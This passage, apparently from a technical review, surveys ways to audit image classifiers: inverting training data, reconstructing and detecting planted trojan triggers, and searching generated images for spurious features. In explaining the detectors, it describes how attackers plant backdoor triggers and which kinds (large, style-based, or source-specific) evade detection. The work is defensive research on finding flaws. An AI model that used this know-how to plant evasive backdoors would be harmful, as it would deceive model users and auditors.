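The same study found signs of sexual content in the hidden training data. For the names of five female celebrities, a safety filter flagged an average of 66 of 100 images produced by inversion, compared with 14 for four male celebrities. The averages were 37 and 11 for a similar model trained on LAION-400M, a public dataset in which other researchers had found explicit images, and 17 and 10.5 for a model trained on the larger LAION-2B. The LAION-400M result supports the idea that inversion can reveal what is in a dataset. However, Kazemi and colleagues caution that an association found this way may not affect CLIP's behaviour in ordinary use.

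### Typical backgrounds and rare failures

Class inversion is best at showing what usually appeared with a class in the training images. DeepInversion's images, for example, show water around catamarans and clouds around balloons. Yin and colleagues note that the backgrounds are mostly simplified, such as green for grass and blue for ocean. They suggest that the network may have kept only what it needed to classify, but that the uniform starting noise may also be responsible. A blue background therefore suggests what the training images contained but doesn't prove it.

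The matching term makes rare features less likely to appear in synthesized inputs. Suppose one channel responds only to a hospital token, with an activation of 1 for the 1% of training scans that show it and 0 for the rest. Its stored mean is 0.01 and its stored variance is 0.0099. A synthesized batch with no tokens incurs a penalty of only 0.02, while a batch with a token in every scan incurs a penalty of 1.0. Adding the token to every scan might still lower the class loss if the token strongly suggests pneumonia, but it would raise the matching penalty. If the token appeared in half the training scans, the penalty for leaving it out would be 0.75.

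Attacks that aim to recover private data have a similar weakness. Li, Bai and colleagues (2025) observe in *A Sample-Level Evaluation and Generative Framework for Model Inversion Attacks* that recent attacks can capture a person's general appearance, but even the most advanced one fails to recover many individual training images.

Training-data reconstruction could be an exception, because it recovers images near the boundary between classes. For a bird classifier that relies on backgrounds, these might well include the few waterbirds on land. Such images would be useful to an auditor, but nobody has shown that the method works on a network of practical size.

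For other known biases, the evidence comes from methods that use real images. *Spuriosity Rankings* (2022), which starts from the training data, found racial bias in a hair-colour classifier. Classifiers trained on ImageNet are known to rely on watermarks written in Chinese, and *Labeling Neural Representations with Inverse Recognition* (2023) traced this to a particular neuron by adding 100 images to the dataset. That test required someone to suspect the watermarks already. No one has tested whether inversion would have revealed either bias to someone who didn't suspect it.

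### The privacy cost

An inversion that shows an auditor more of the training data may also expose more about the people in it. A blurred chest X-ray with a bright token in the corner might be enough to suggest that the model uses the token as a shortcut. A perfect reconstruction would show the token more clearly, but it would also expose a patient's medical record. Haim and colleagues raise this privacy risk for medical devices with models trained on sensitive records.

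Ho and colleagues' results suggest that the risk for face classifiers is real, though earlier work overstated it. In the most successful of the attacks they rechecked, Gemini still matched 79.9% of the reconstructions to the right person. An audit of such a classifier could therefore produce recognizable portraits of people who never agreed to take part. A developer who withholds the training photographs for privacy reasons has the same reason to restrict access to the weights. Rigaki and Garcia (2023) note that adversarial training can affect how much a model leaks, so adversarially trained networks, which are the easiest to inspect, may not carry the same privacy risk as ordinary ones.

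Differential privacy is a partial solution. It limits how much any one training example can affect the model, usually by adding noise during training, which often lowers accuracy somewhat. The model can still learn a shortcut that appears in thousands of photographs, and class inversion might reveal it. A flaw that depends on a handful of patients would be much harder to find, because the protection hides the influence of individual records.

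## Reconstructing the feature that triggers an error

Prototype generation and class inversion are ways to synthesize a typical member of a class. Someone looking for errors may learn more by finding what makes the model assign images of other classes to that class. The examiner starts with ordinary photographs that the model classifies correctly and searches for a single change that, applied to all of them, makes the model predict a chosen class t.

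Researchers developed this search to find trojans, planted flaws that many papers call backdoors. A trojaned model works normally until the input contains a particular feature, called the trigger. To plant a trojan, an attacker can paste a small white square onto some training images and relabel them as class t. The trained network then predicts t for almost any image with the square. Its accuracy on other images barely changes, so an ordinary test set will not reveal the trojan.

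### Searching for the smallest trigger

Wang, Yao and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Cleanse*, describe a trigger with a pattern d, which holds colours, and a mask m, which holds a number from 0 to 1 for each position in the image. Where the mask is 1, the pattern replaces the original pixel, and where it is 0, the pixel stays as it was. The search looks for the m and d that minimize

loss(f((1 − m)x + m·d), t) + λ|m|

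over a set of ordinary images x. The loss is low when the network f predicts class t, and |m| is the sum of the mask's values, which is roughly the number of pixels covered. The program adjusts λ as it goes, so that the trigger ends up small but still turns more than 99% of the images into t.

This search can separate the two waterbird classifiers whose highest-scoring images were identical. Classifier A scored an image as 0.95b + 0.05w, where b stands for the bird and w for the water, and classifier B had the weights the other way round. The search starts from a landbird on land (b = 0, w = 0) and looks for the smallest change that lifts the score above 0.5. For A, it changes the bird, raising b to about 0.53, because no amount of water is enough by itself. For B, it changes the background, raising w to about 0.53.

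Wang, Yao and colleagues tested six trojaned networks that recognized digits, traffic signs or faces. In four of them, the trigger was a white square covering about 1% of the image, and the search found a similar pattern in the same place. For traffic signs, the real square covered 16 pixels, and the values in the reconstructed mask added up to 14.7. The other two networks had larger triggers, designed to activate particular units. Their reconstructions looked different from the real triggers, appeared in different places and were less than a sixth of the size. All six reconstructions still triggered the error on more than 97.5% of images. A reconstruction can therefore prove that a flaw exists even when it doesn't show what the attacker planted.

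### Comparing the classes

The search returns a pattern for every class, even in a clean network, because covering enough of any photograph with a picture of a duck will make the network predict "duck". Neural Cleanse therefore repeats the search for each class and checks whether one class has an unusually small mask.

Suppose a network with ten classes gives mask sizes of 88, 90, 92, 94, 96, 98, 100, 102, 104 and 25. The median is 95. The distances from the median are 7, 5, 3, 1, 1, 3, 5, 7, 9 and 70, and their median is 5. Multiplying this by 1.4826 gives about 7.41, which is comparable to a standard deviation for normally distributed data. A class's anomaly index is its distance from the median divided by this number. The last class has an index of about 9.4, far above the usual cutoff of 2. The next highest index is about 1.2. The test uses medians because one extreme value hardly moves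 them. With an ordinary mean and standard deviation, the outlier would inflate the standard deviation and be only 2.8 standard deviations from the mean.

The six trojaned networks all had a class with an index above 3, and the clean versions of the same networks had none above 2. But in a trojaned face recognizer with 1,283 classes, the test also flagged 23 classes that had no trigger, about as many as chance would produce. If the mask sizes of clean classes were normally distributed, 2.3% of them, or 29 of 1,282, would fall below the cutoff. A clean network with ten classes would then have about a one in five chance of a false alarm. The clean networks in this experiment had no false alarms, which suggests the distribution is not quite normal, but there were only a few of them.

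The test also assumes that most classes are clean. If five of the ten classes had mask sizes of 25, 26, 27, 28 and 29, and the other five had 96, 98, 100, 102 and 104, the median would be 62.5 and the scaled deviation 53.4. The class with the smallest mask would have an index of only 0.7. Wang, Yao and colleagues saw this happen in a network that classified 43 types of traffic sign. The test became unreliable once more than eight types had triggers, although each of those still had a smaller mask than any clean type.

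### TABOR's extra penalties

Guo, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *TABOR*, found that Neural Cleanse often missed a trojan when they changed the trigger's size, shape or position, and that it flagged a clean network. Many of the false triggers were very large or widely scattered, and others covered the main object. TABOR adds four penalties to the search:

- One grows with the size of the mask, and with any colour left in the pattern outside it.
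- One adds up the squared differences between neighbouring mask values, which discourages scattered dots.
- One blanks out the masked area and penalizes the trigger if the network can no longer recognize the original object. This discourages triggers that cover the object.
- One shows the network the trigger alone and penalizes it if the prediction is not t, which removes pixels that contribute nothing.

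TABOR also replaces mask size in the outlier test with a score that combines the trigger's size, smoothness and performance on these checks.

Guo and colleagues measured how closely each reconstruction matched the real trigger with the F1 score, which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no overlap. Over 20 trojaned traffic-sign networks, Neural Cleanse averaged 0.45 and TABOR 0.64. On ImageNet photographs, which have many more pixels, Neural Cleanse never recovered more than 14% of the trigger's area. TABOR averaged 0.64 on these photographs for a black square trigger, but only about 0.20 for the Firefox logo. It still detected most of the logo trojans, so an examiner could know that a network has a trojan but know little about what triggers it.

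Each penalty is a prior about attackers. Guo and colleagues consider only simple shapes and common symbols placed near the corners of an image, because they assume an attacker would not want to hide the object. They also assume that the user sees only the model's output probabilities, but they search with Adam, which needs gradients. A user with only query access would have to estimate the gradients from many queries.

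### Patches that people can recognize

*Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (2020) points out that Neural Cleanse in effect searches for the smallest adversarial patch. An adversarial patch is a picture that causes a chosen misclassification when added to a scene. The usual search fixes the patch's size and adjusts only its colours. At each step, it pastes the patch into different source images at random positions, scales and angles, and changes the colours to raise the average probability of class t. Brown, Mané and colleagues introduced the method in *Adversarial Patch* (2017), and their best-known patch made a classifier label a banana as a toaster.

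That patch resembled a toaster. It was useful to an attacker but would be little help in finding spurious features, since a classifier should respond to toasters. Patches made by adjusting pixels can also be hard to interpret, for the same reasons as simple feature visualizations.

Robust feature-level adversaries address both problems by using a pretrained image generator to create the patch. *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools* (Casper, Nadeau et al., 2021) introduced a version that perturbs the generator's internal activations until the patch causes the error. It can also penalize patches that look like class t, so that the final patch resembles something else. Another version fine-tunes the generator's weights instead, which lets it produce many different patches for the same error.

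SNAFUE, which Casper and colleagues used in their 2023 tests, replaces the synthetic patches with natural ones from a library of ordinary pictures. It matches natural patches to synthetic ones by their effect on activations in one of the classifier's late layers, pastes the best candidates into source images, and keeps those that most increase the probability of t. The output is a set of real pictures, so an examiner no longer has to guess what a strange texture represents. However, SNAFUE will miss a trigger that resembles nothing in the library.

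An examiner can test a hypothesis about what triggers an error with a copy/paste check, which involves pasting a natural object into a photograph and seeing whether the predicted error occurs. In *Activation Atlas* (2019), Carter, Armstrong and colleagues noticed that synthesized pictures of the features a classifier associated with great white sharks included something like the stitching on a baseball. When they pasted a baseball into a photograph of a grey whale, the classifier predicted "great white shark". Few people would have thought to test for this error without the synthesized pictures.

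One such photograph shows that the error can happen, but not how often it does. As with pasted backgrounds, the examiner also needs a control, such as an unrelated object of the same size in the same place. If the added object belongs to class t, the new prediction may be reasonable.

Nearly all these methods need more than the model:

| Method | Access to the model | Other requirements |
|---|---|---|
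| Neural Cleanse | Gradients | Ordinary source images |
| TABOR | Gradients, or many queries to estimate them | Ordinary source images with correct labels |
| Adversarial patches | Gradients | Ordinary source images |
| Robust feature-level adversaries | Gradients | Source images and a pretrained generator |
| SNAFUE | Gradients and internal activations | Source images, a way to synthesize patches, and a library of natural patches |
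| Copy/paste check | Queries | Photographs, and a hypothesis to test |

The source images can come from outside the training set. Wang, Yao and colleagues report that Neural Cleanse works about equally well with test images, and *Single Image Backdoor Inversion via Robust Smoothed Classifiers* (2023) reconstructs triggers from a single clean image.

### Detectors that use no images

Several methods don't need source images. DeepInspect (2019) uses model inversion to make substitutes for the training images, then trains a generator to produce triggers for each class and compares the triggers' sizes.

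*Practical Detection of Trojan Neural Networks* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) presents a data-free detector that starts from random noise and changes it to maximize the response of units near the end of the network. In a trojaned network, these changes can reproduce the trigger. The paper reports an average AUROC of 0.99, which means that a randomly chosen trojaned network scored as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one about 99% of the time.

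Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *FreeEagle*, skip the image altogether. Their method cuts the network in two at a middle layer and works as follows:

1. For each class, start with random activations at the cut and adjust them until the second half of the network confidently predicts that class.
2. Record the small probabilities that the network gives to all the other classes.
3. Average these for each class, and check whether one class receives far more than the rest.

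FreeEagle is based on the idea that a trojaned network has to let the trigger override the features of other classes, and that this slightly raises the target class's probabilities even when the trigger is absent. FreeEagle detected 97% to 99% of trojans with patch triggers that worked on every class, and wrongly flagged 3% or 4% of clean networks.

*Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing* (Yu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) introduces HTell, which feeds random numbers into the last part of the network, called the head, and checks whether the predictions concentrate on one class. On 4,850 trojaned and 426 clean networks, it caught 99.03% of the trojaned networks and wrongly flagged 2.11% of the clean ones, taking about 13 milliseconds per network. *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection* (Yu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) presents DFBScanner, which looks for unusual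 statistics in the weights of the final layer, without running the network. Its detection rate was 97.17%, with 0.95% false alarms.

Yu, Yin and colleagues also ran the older detectors on a smaller set of 1,350 trojaned and 232 clean networks. Two other recent methods, MM-BD and BARBIE, also need no images. MM-BD looks for anomalies in the largest logits a class can reach, and BARBIE looks for them in the network's later layers.

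| Detector | Trojaned networks caught | Clean networks wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse (with images) | 56% | 14% |
| Data-free detector of 2020 | 8% | 10% |
| FreeEagle | 35% | 13% |
| MM-BD | 35% | 19% |
| BARBIE | 88% | 59% |
| HTell | 99% | 2% |

(The first two rows are averages of the study's figures for its four datasets, weighted by the number of networks. Its own totals for those rows, such as 47% for Neural Cleanse, do not match these figures.)

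The 2020 detector was near-perfect in its own paper but no better than guessing in this one, and FreeEagle also did far worse than in its own tests. Part of the reason is that this study counted a detection only if the method also named the right target class, except for BARBIE, which cannot name one. Results also depend on how researchers set thresholds. Fu and colleagues chose a separate threshold for each kind of trojan, using other networks with the same kind, but an auditor would not know which kind to expect. Calibrating HTell's settings for each architecture took 570 reference networks, 485 of them trojaned, and training those networks requires data. HTell's own figures may also fall when other researchers test it on trojans they choose.

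Even a low rate of false alarms matters when trojans are rare. If 10 of 1,000 networks on a model-sharing site had trojans, HTell would catch about 10 and flag about 21 clean ones. Someone would then have to investigate about 31 networks without knowing the trigger, because neither HTell nor DFBScanner reconstructs it. Both can identify the suspect class, but not the inputs that will cause the error.

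### Triggers that the search misses

Neural Cleanse depends on triggers being small. When Wang, Yao and colleagues enlarged the white square trigger on traffic signs beyond 14 by 14 pixels, or 19% of the image, the mask that the method reconstructed was no longer unusually small compared with the masks for clean classes. The size limit depends on how much of an image must change for the model to assign it to a clean class. It was 18% of the image for digits and 39% for the large face recognizer.

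Some triggers have no fixed pattern. Wang, Mei and colleagues (2022) note in *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers* that searching for a static pattern fails when the trigger is a change of style. In Fu and colleagues' tests, Neural Cleanse found 75% to 100% of patch triggers but only 13% to 51% of triggers that applied a filter to the whole picture, such as a vintage-photograph effect. It found 68% to 100% of triggers that blended a faint pattern over the whole image, perhaps because a small part of such a pattern is enough to cause the error.

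*DISTIL* (Mirzaei, Taghavi and colleagues, 2025) avoids the assumption about size by using a diffusion model, which generates an image by gradually removing noise. At each step, the examined classifier's gradient pushes the image towards the target class and away from a source class, and the program adds a little random noise to discourage fragile adversarial patterns. For trojans that slightly warp the whole image, DISTIL separated trojaned from clean networks with 84.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 63.7% for Neural Cleanse. Its accuracy averaged 88.5% over a range of trojans. In the hardest round of another benchmark, accuracy was 80.4% with the diffusion model and 57.4% when the program adjusted pixels instead. The method needs no data to reconstruct the trigger, but to decide whether a network is trojaned, it adds the trigger to held-out images and measures how much the predictions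 change.

A trigger may also work on only one source class. An attacker might train a face recognizer so that a pair of glasses turns one employee into the director but has no effect on anyone else. The basic search requires a trigger that works on images of every class, so it would miss the glasses. Fu and colleagues found that Neural Cleanse detected at most 33% of such trojans, while FreeEagle detected between 70% and 89%. Neural Cleanse can search each pair of source and target classes separately, and this worked in a small test on digits. But the face recognizer has 1,283 classes, so there are about 1.6 million pairs. At 14.6 seconds per search, checking them all would take about nine months.

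The search can also find only one trigger when there are several. Wang, Yao and colleagues planted nine triggers in a network, each a white square in a different position, all leading to the same class. A single run found only one of them, so they had to retrain the network to ignore that trigger and search again. After three rounds, none of the nine worked more than 5% of the time.

Some classes have small triggers even in clean networks. *Pick your Poison* (2023) shows that Neural Cleanse can find highly effective triggers for classes without a trojan, and one such trigger, for "airplane", looks like an airplane. Similar classes can make FreeEagle less reliable. In a clean network, activations made for "dog" also raised the probability of "cat", which made "cat" look like the target of a trojan. When a network had both this natural similarity and a weak trojan, neither class stood out,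 and the score was lower than for a clean network. Fu and colleagues therefore flag unusually low scores as well as high ones.

### From planted triggers to accidental ones

Like a trigger, a spurious feature learned by accident can change the prediction when it is added to an input. Fu and colleagues describe a trojan whose trigger, a green meadow, makes the network label a sheep as a wolf. An examiner who found that flaw could not tell from the network alone whether someone had planted it. But the detectors were built to find trojans, and much of what helps them do this hinders them when the flaw is accidental.

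The first obstacle is that accidental features usually have weaker effects than planted triggers, as the faces in the mortarboard photographs did. An attacker makes sure that a trigger nearly always works, and Neural Cleanse looks for patterns that change the model's classification of more than 99% of images. If water made a model classify 40% of landbirds as waterbirds, the search would have to keep adding to the pattern until the other 60% were misclassified too, and the result might show a duck's head as prominently as the water. An examiner could accept a lower success rate, but would then also find more meaningless patterns.

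Size is also a problem, because a background fills much of the picture. The outlier test assumes that few classes are affected, but many classes may share a background, as when every seabird in a dataset has water behind it. The test cannot work with only two classes, because both mask sizes are equally far from their median and each has an index of 1/1.4826, or 0.67, whatever the sizes are. It could therefore never flag the waterbird classifier or a detector that distinguishes pneumonia from healthy lungs.

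Some methods deliberately discard accidental triggers. Guo and colleagues exclude them from TABOR's task, arguing that they are less reliable than planted ones and that defensive training can largely remove them. They regard many of the false alarms they studied as naturally occurring triggers. Mirzaei and colleagues also expect clean networks to have learned some shortcuts, and their method relies on trojans being much stronger. For an auditor looking for spurious features, these false alarms are the place to start. Some will be adversarial noise and others, like the airplane, will show what really defines the class, but a few may be unknown shortcuts.

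Adversarial patches, feature-level adversaries and SNAFUE should carry over better. They don't depend on one class standing out, and an examiner can choose any source and target, such as landbirds and waterbirds. They work best for compact objects, so they seem more likely to find a hospital's metal token than a stretch of water behind a bird. To test the effect of the water, the examiner would have to replace the whole background, which requires outlining the bird but no knowledge of the training data.

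## Searching through image generators and words

An examiner can use a text-to-image generator to make a picture of a landbird on water without outlining the bird in a photograph. A program can also use the generator to search for failures by adjusting a few hundred numbers or a handful of words instead of the 150,528 numbers in an image.

The main advantage of searching through a pretrained image generator is that almost every candidate looks like a photograph. The generator replaces the handwritten penalties of feature visualization with what it learned from a very large number of real pictures. If the search produces words, the result is also easier to test, because the examiner can collect photographs that match a word such as "lake".

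### Weighing activation against realism

Zhou and colleagues give a mathematical account of what such a search should aim for. Let p(x) be the probability of image x among natural images, and s(x) the activation it causes. They propose drawing images from the distribution

q(x) ∝ p(x) · exp(βs(x))

where ∝ means "is proportional to" and β sets how much the activation counts. When β is 0, the formula gives ordinary images. As β grows, it favours strong activations more and more, however rare the images that cause them.

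Suppose there are only three kinds of image, and that the unit responds to water:

| Kind of image | Share of natural images | Activation | Share of q at β = 1 | Share of q at β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday scene | 0.9 | 1 | 31% | 0.8% |
| Lake | 0.099999 | 4 | 69% | 38% |
| Noise | 0.000001 | 10 | 0.3% | 61% |

Pure maximization selects the noise because it doesn't factor in how rare the noise is. At β = 1, lakes have a weight of 0.099999 × e⁴, or about 5.5, while noise has a weight of only 0.02, so most of the pictures show what the unit usually responds to. But noise overtakes lakes once β exceeds about 1.9. An examiner therefore still has to choose β, much like the penalty weight λ in ordinary feature visualization.

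Zhou and colleagues chose this formula because, of all distributions with a given average activation, it differs least from the distribution of natural images, as measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence. It also changes gradually, unlike a common alternative that keeps only the images whose activation exceeds a threshold. In the example, raising that threshold from 3.9 to 4.1 would change the remaining images from almost all lakes to all noise.

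The same weighting can hide a real flaw. If the third kind of image were a scan with a rare metal token, setting β to 1 would suppress it as much as it suppresses noise. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that favouring natural images may miss evidence that influences the model but looks unnatural.

The EnergyDPS method uses a diffusion model to stand in for p. At each denoising step, the diffusion model predicts the finished image. EnergyDPS measures the activation that this prediction causes, then nudges the current image along the gradient of that activation. EnergyDPS uses no text. The result is an approximation because exact sampling would need a correction that is intractable to compute.

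The researchers tested EnergyDPS on 100 features inside DINOv3, a general-purpose vision model. Four people and two AI models rated from 1 to 4 how clearly each set of four pictures showed a shared concept, without knowing which method had made the pictures. All six gave EnergyDPS a higher average than MACO. The people's ratings averaged 2.9 for EnergyDPS and 2.0 for MACO, although one person's averages were close (2.90 and 2.77). Nobody knows the correct meaning of these features, so the study measured how clear the pictures were, not whether they matched the features' meanings.

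When the researchers set a low activation for a feature related to tennis, the pictures mostly showed green courts and line markings, often without a ball. At high activations, the pictures consistently showed a ball. Maximizing the activation would have shown the ball but might well have left out the court, which someone looking for a background shortcut needs to see.

### DiffExplainer

Pennisi, Bellitto and colleagues (2024), in *Diffexplainer*, search over the text that a diffusion model receives. For a chosen class, the program works as follows:

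1. Write a prompt in which some positions hold ordinary words and others hold adjustable numbers like ProDG's, called a soft prompt.
2. Draw random noise and have the diffusion model turn it into a picture that fits the prompt, using a fast version that needs fewer than ten steps.
3. Run the picture through the classifier and compute the loss for the chosen class.
4. Compute the gradient of the loss back through the classifier and the generator, and adjust the soft prompt to reduce it.
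5. Return to step 2 with new noise.

The new noise matters because a prompt tuned to one noise pattern might work only for the picture made from that pattern. The final prompt has to produce many different pictures that the classifier assigns to the class.

The pictures synthesized for an older ImageNet classifier's "bee" class showed flowers but no bee, and those for "dog sled" showed dogs, snow and trees but no sled. An earlier method that searched through a more limited generator had produced pictures of bees for "bee", which may have hidden the shortcut. The classifier makes an error when it labels a picture of flowers "bee", but this shows the error only on generated images. The next step would be to test it on photographs of flowers without bees.

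To test how often such leads are right, Pennisi and colleagues compared DiffExplainer with Salient ImageNet, a dataset in which people had labelled the five most important features for each class as core or spurious. DiffExplainer made ten pictures for each feature, and another model measured how much of each picture the named object covered. If the object was mostly missing, the program called the feature spurious. It agreed with the human labels more than 80% of the time for animal classes whose features were all core or all spurious, but only about 50% of the time, no better than guessing, for classes with a mixture. The researchers blame the quality of the human labels, which may be part of the reason, but an examiner most needs help telling features apart in the mixed classes.

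DiffExplainer was also tested on a deliberately biased age classifier, trained on faces in which each age group came from one ethnic group. DiffExplainer's pictures clearly reflected this pairing, but the bias was extreme and the people judging the pictures knew about it. The method sometimes gets stuck and produces unclear pictures, depending on the random starting point.

### DEXTER: from soft prompts to words

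A soft prompt can't be read, so someone has to interpret the pictures. Carnemolla, Pennisi and colleagues (2025), in *DEXTER*, make the search choose real words instead:

1. Start with a sentence that has blanks, such as "a picture of a ___ with ___ and ___".
2. Put a soft prompt of 768 numbers in front of it and feed both to BERT, a language model trained to fill in missing words.
3. Choose a word for each blank from BERT's scores, using a form of random choice that still allows gradients to pass through.
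4. Have Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image diffusion model, draw the completed sentence.
5. Run the picture through the examined classifier and compute the loss for the target class.
6. Use the gradient to adjust the soft prompt, which is the only thing that changes, and return to step 2.

The gradient is weak after passing back through so many models, so the program also tracks which word has had the best average result so far for each blank, and rewards BERT for choosing it again. Without this reward, prompts with several blanks almost never worked.

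To write a report, DEXTER generates 50 pictures that the classifier assigns to the target class. GPT-4o mini captions each picture. A second copy of GPT-4o mini then uses the captions to describe what the class seems to depend on and to label the class as biased or not.

Carnemolla and colleagues evaluated the prompts on 30 ImageNet classes, half of them with only spurious features among their top five and half with only core features. They generated 100 pictures from each final prompt and counted how many the classifier assigned to the right class. The numbers after ± are standard deviations across classes:

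| Source of the prompt | Spurious classes | Core classes |
|---|---|---|
| Class name | 43.1 ± 38.9 | 86.4 ± 23.8 |
| ChatGPT's description of the class | 41.2 ± 40.8 | 78.5 ± 34.0 |
| Captions of DiffExplainer's pictures | 33.2 ± 41.1 | 47.7 ± 44.8 |
| DEXTER | 63.0 ± 31.2 | 87.9 ± 15.1 |

For core classes, DEXTER did barely better than a prompt that only named the class, such as "a tiger". For spurious classes it scored 20 points higher, which fits the idea that those classes depend on something their names leave out. But the scores varied widely, and there were only 15 classes of each kind. If the two sets of scores were independent, the standard error of that 20-point difference would be about 13 points. Comparing the methods class by class would be more precise.

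The researchers checked the reports class by class by adding the most prominent visual cue from each report to a prompt with the class name. The average score rose from 64.7 to 81.1, with a 95% confidence interval for the gain of 7 to 25 points. Scores rose for twenty classes and fell for three. For "rifle", the cue "individuals in dark clothing" lowered the score by 17 points.

This is good evidence that the reports are not simply made up, but weaker evidence that the classifier relies on the cues, because a cue also changes what the generator draws. For example, the score for "space bar" rose from 6 to 57, possibly just because the extra words made it clear that the picture should show a keyboard.

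The search can also end with an uninformative word. "Patio" was one of the classes whose top five features were all spurious. In one run, the program's best word moved from unrelated choices to "house", "courtyard" and "terrace", and finally to "patio".

Each class takes about ten minutes on high-end GPUs, so checking all 1,000 ImageNet classes would take about a week. That is practical for an audit, but the method also requires gradients from the classifier being tested.

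### How far DEXTER is data-free

Carnemolla and colleagues describe DEXTER as fully data-free, and its search for words does use no training data. For a classifier trained on Waterbirds, it found "seas", "sea", "lake" and "harbor" for waterbirds, and "fence", "woods", "jungle" and "backyard" for landbirds. For a blond-hair classifier trained on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs in which few blond people are men, it found "woman", "person", "head" and "girl". Both lists contain strong leads.

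The most impressive figures required the dataset. As in the test of UNBOX, the researchers used the words to sort the images into groups and then retrained the classifier. If CLIP rated a photograph of a landbird as closer to the waterbird words, it went into the group of exceptions. The results were as follows:

| Training | CelebA, worst group | Waterbirds, worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 47.7% | 62.6% |
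| With groups based on DEXTER's words | 91.3% | 90.5% |
| With the true group labels | 90.0% | 89.9% |

The results table lists DEXTER as the only method that uses no data, but sorting and retraining both used the labelled images. Still, judging by the figures, the words seem to have separated the groups about as well as the true labels did.

The evidence for the written reports is thinner. Carnemolla and colleagues trained two classifiers to tell people in their twenties from people in their fifties, one on data in which the younger group was mostly men and the older group mostly women, and the other on balanced data. They then had the same language model write reports from captions of the real training images, and measured how similar these were to DEXTER's reports. On a scale where 1 means the same meaning, the scores were 0.92 and 0.91 for the biased classifier's two classes, and 0.85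 and 0.91 for the unbiased classifier's.

The two reports might therefore be highly similar only because they describe the same age group and follow the same template. A better test would check whether the score falls when the biased classifier's report is compared with one based on the balanced data.

DEXTER's verdicts were mostly right. It called both classes of the biased classifier biased and neither class of the balanced one. But the researchers had planted a bias toward men in the younger class, and DEXTER's report on that class dwelt on skin tone and facial features and mentioned only a "slight focus" on men. People rated the reports at about 4 out of 5, but they knew about the planted bias. As in Adebayo and colleagues' study, this does not show that the reports would help someone who did not already suspect a bias.

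### Changing one factor at a time

An examiner can also use a generator to run a controlled experiment. *Synthetic Designed Experiments for Diagnosing Vision Model Failures* (Sarkar, 2026) borrows a method from statistics in which the examiner varies several factors according to a plan and measures how much of the error each one explains.

Suppose an examiner generates four pictures of landbirds, and the classifier's loss on them is as follows:

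| | Dim light | Bright light |
|---|---|---|
| Land background | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Water background | 0.7 | 0.9 |

The F-value for a factor is the variance between its groups divided by the variance within them. For the background, the group averages are 0.2 and 0.8, and F is 0.36/0.02 = 18. For the light, the averages are 0.4 and 0.6, and F is 0.04/0.18 = 0.22. The same four pictures test both factors and show that the background matters far more.

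Testing every combination of five factors with two settings each takes 32 images, but Sarkar proposes a plan that uses eight. With only eight, the effect of one factor can't be separated from the joint effects of others. A standard plan that separates them needs 16. Sarkar's audits used 400 and 5,000 images.

One audit tested a network that had learned to label objects in computer-drawn scenes from training images that varied only in the objects' material. Background complexity had an F-value of 89.8, compared with 10.3 for the next factor, light strength. Material had an F-value of 1.5, which was not significant.

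The audit tests one factor at a time, so it can miss the kind of shortcut that Waterbirds contains. A classifier that uses only the background gets every landbird on land right and every waterbird on land wrong. If each combination of bird and background has the same number of images, its error rate is 50% on land and also 50% on water. The F-value for the background is then zero, even though the background determines every prediction. The four-picture example avoided this problem only because all the birds were landbirds.

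Something similar may have happened in Sarkar's other audit, of a network that classified simple shapes. In its training data, horizontal position predicted the shape perfectly. The F-value for position was statistically significant but only 2.1, compared with 45.9 for orientation, which the training data had covered poorly. Sarkar notes that interacting factors may need a fuller analysis.

Generators can also produce combinations that photographs rarely show, such as purple bananas. In *How Do Diffusion Classifiers Decide?*, Fathi, Ayar and colleagues (2026) tested whether OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP, could match a colour to the right fruit when the picture also contained another object. It chose the other object's colour 86.7% of the time with natural colours, but only 36.1% of the time with generated pictures of oddly coloured fruit. Much of the error seems to come from learned associations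 between fruits and colours, although the two sets of pictures may also differ in other ways.

Someone still has to choose which factors to test. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (Li, Lopez Camuñas et al., 2025) gives this job to an AI agent called SAIA. The agent proposes an attribute the model may rely on, generates or edits pictures to test it, and compares the model's scores. A separate language model then writes prompts for new pictures with and without the attribute. If the scores for the two sets are too close, the agent revises its hypothesis and tries again, up to ten times.

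SAIA found that CLIP recognizes teachers partly by classroom backgrounds, and that YOLOv8, an object detector, relies on crosswalks to detect pedestrians. The researchers report that neither had been documented before, which makes these some of the more valuable results in this area. The agent needs only the model's scores, though it could also look up high-scoring images in a fixed dataset. Images generated from different prompts can differ in more than the intended attribute. For example, pedestrians on crosswalks might tend to be larger or less hidden, so the crosswalk finding would be more convincing if erasing the crosswalk from real photographs also made YOLOv8 worse at detecting pedestrians.

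### Testing words without pictures

TextCAVs avoids drawing anything. It builds on a method from *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017), which trains a probe on example photographs of a concept, such as stripes, and measures how strongly a class responds to the resulting direction. Nicolson, Gal and Noble (2024), in *TextCAVs*, need only the concept's name:

1. Run a collection of images through both CLIP and the examined network, and record the activations.
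2. Train a linear map that converts CLIP's activations into the network's.
3. Encode the name of a concept with CLIP and apply the map, which gives a direction in the network's activations.
4. Multiply each number in that direction by the class's weight for the same unit, and add up the results.

Suppose the last layer before the logits has two units, and "waterbird" has weights of 2 and 1. If the map turns "lake" into (0.9, 0.1), its score for "waterbird" is 2 × 0.9 + 1 × 0.1 = 1.9. If it turns "beak" into (0.1, 0.9), the score is 1.1, so the class is more sensitive to lakes than to beaks. Once the map exists, an examiner can test a new idea by typing it in.

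Nicolson and colleagues tested the method on chest X-rays. They removed from the training data every patient who had a partly collapsed lung but no medical device, such as a tube or pacemaker, so all the remaining patients with the condition had a device. They then ranked 5,000 sentences from clinical reports by how strongly the class responded to them. Of the top 50 sentences for the condition, 44 mentioned devices and two described the condition itself. For a network trained on the full data, the counts were 13 and 28. The biased network would have looked fine on an ordinary test with the same bias, where its AUROC was 0.81, higher than the normal network's 0.73 on the unbiased test.

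The 13 sentences for the normal network are harder to interpret. They may reflect a weaker shortcut in the original data or errors in the linear map. Comparing the network with a clean version can help, but auditors rarely have one. *The SaTML '24 CNN Interpretability Competition* describes how the third-place TextCAVs team used this comparison to look for trojans.

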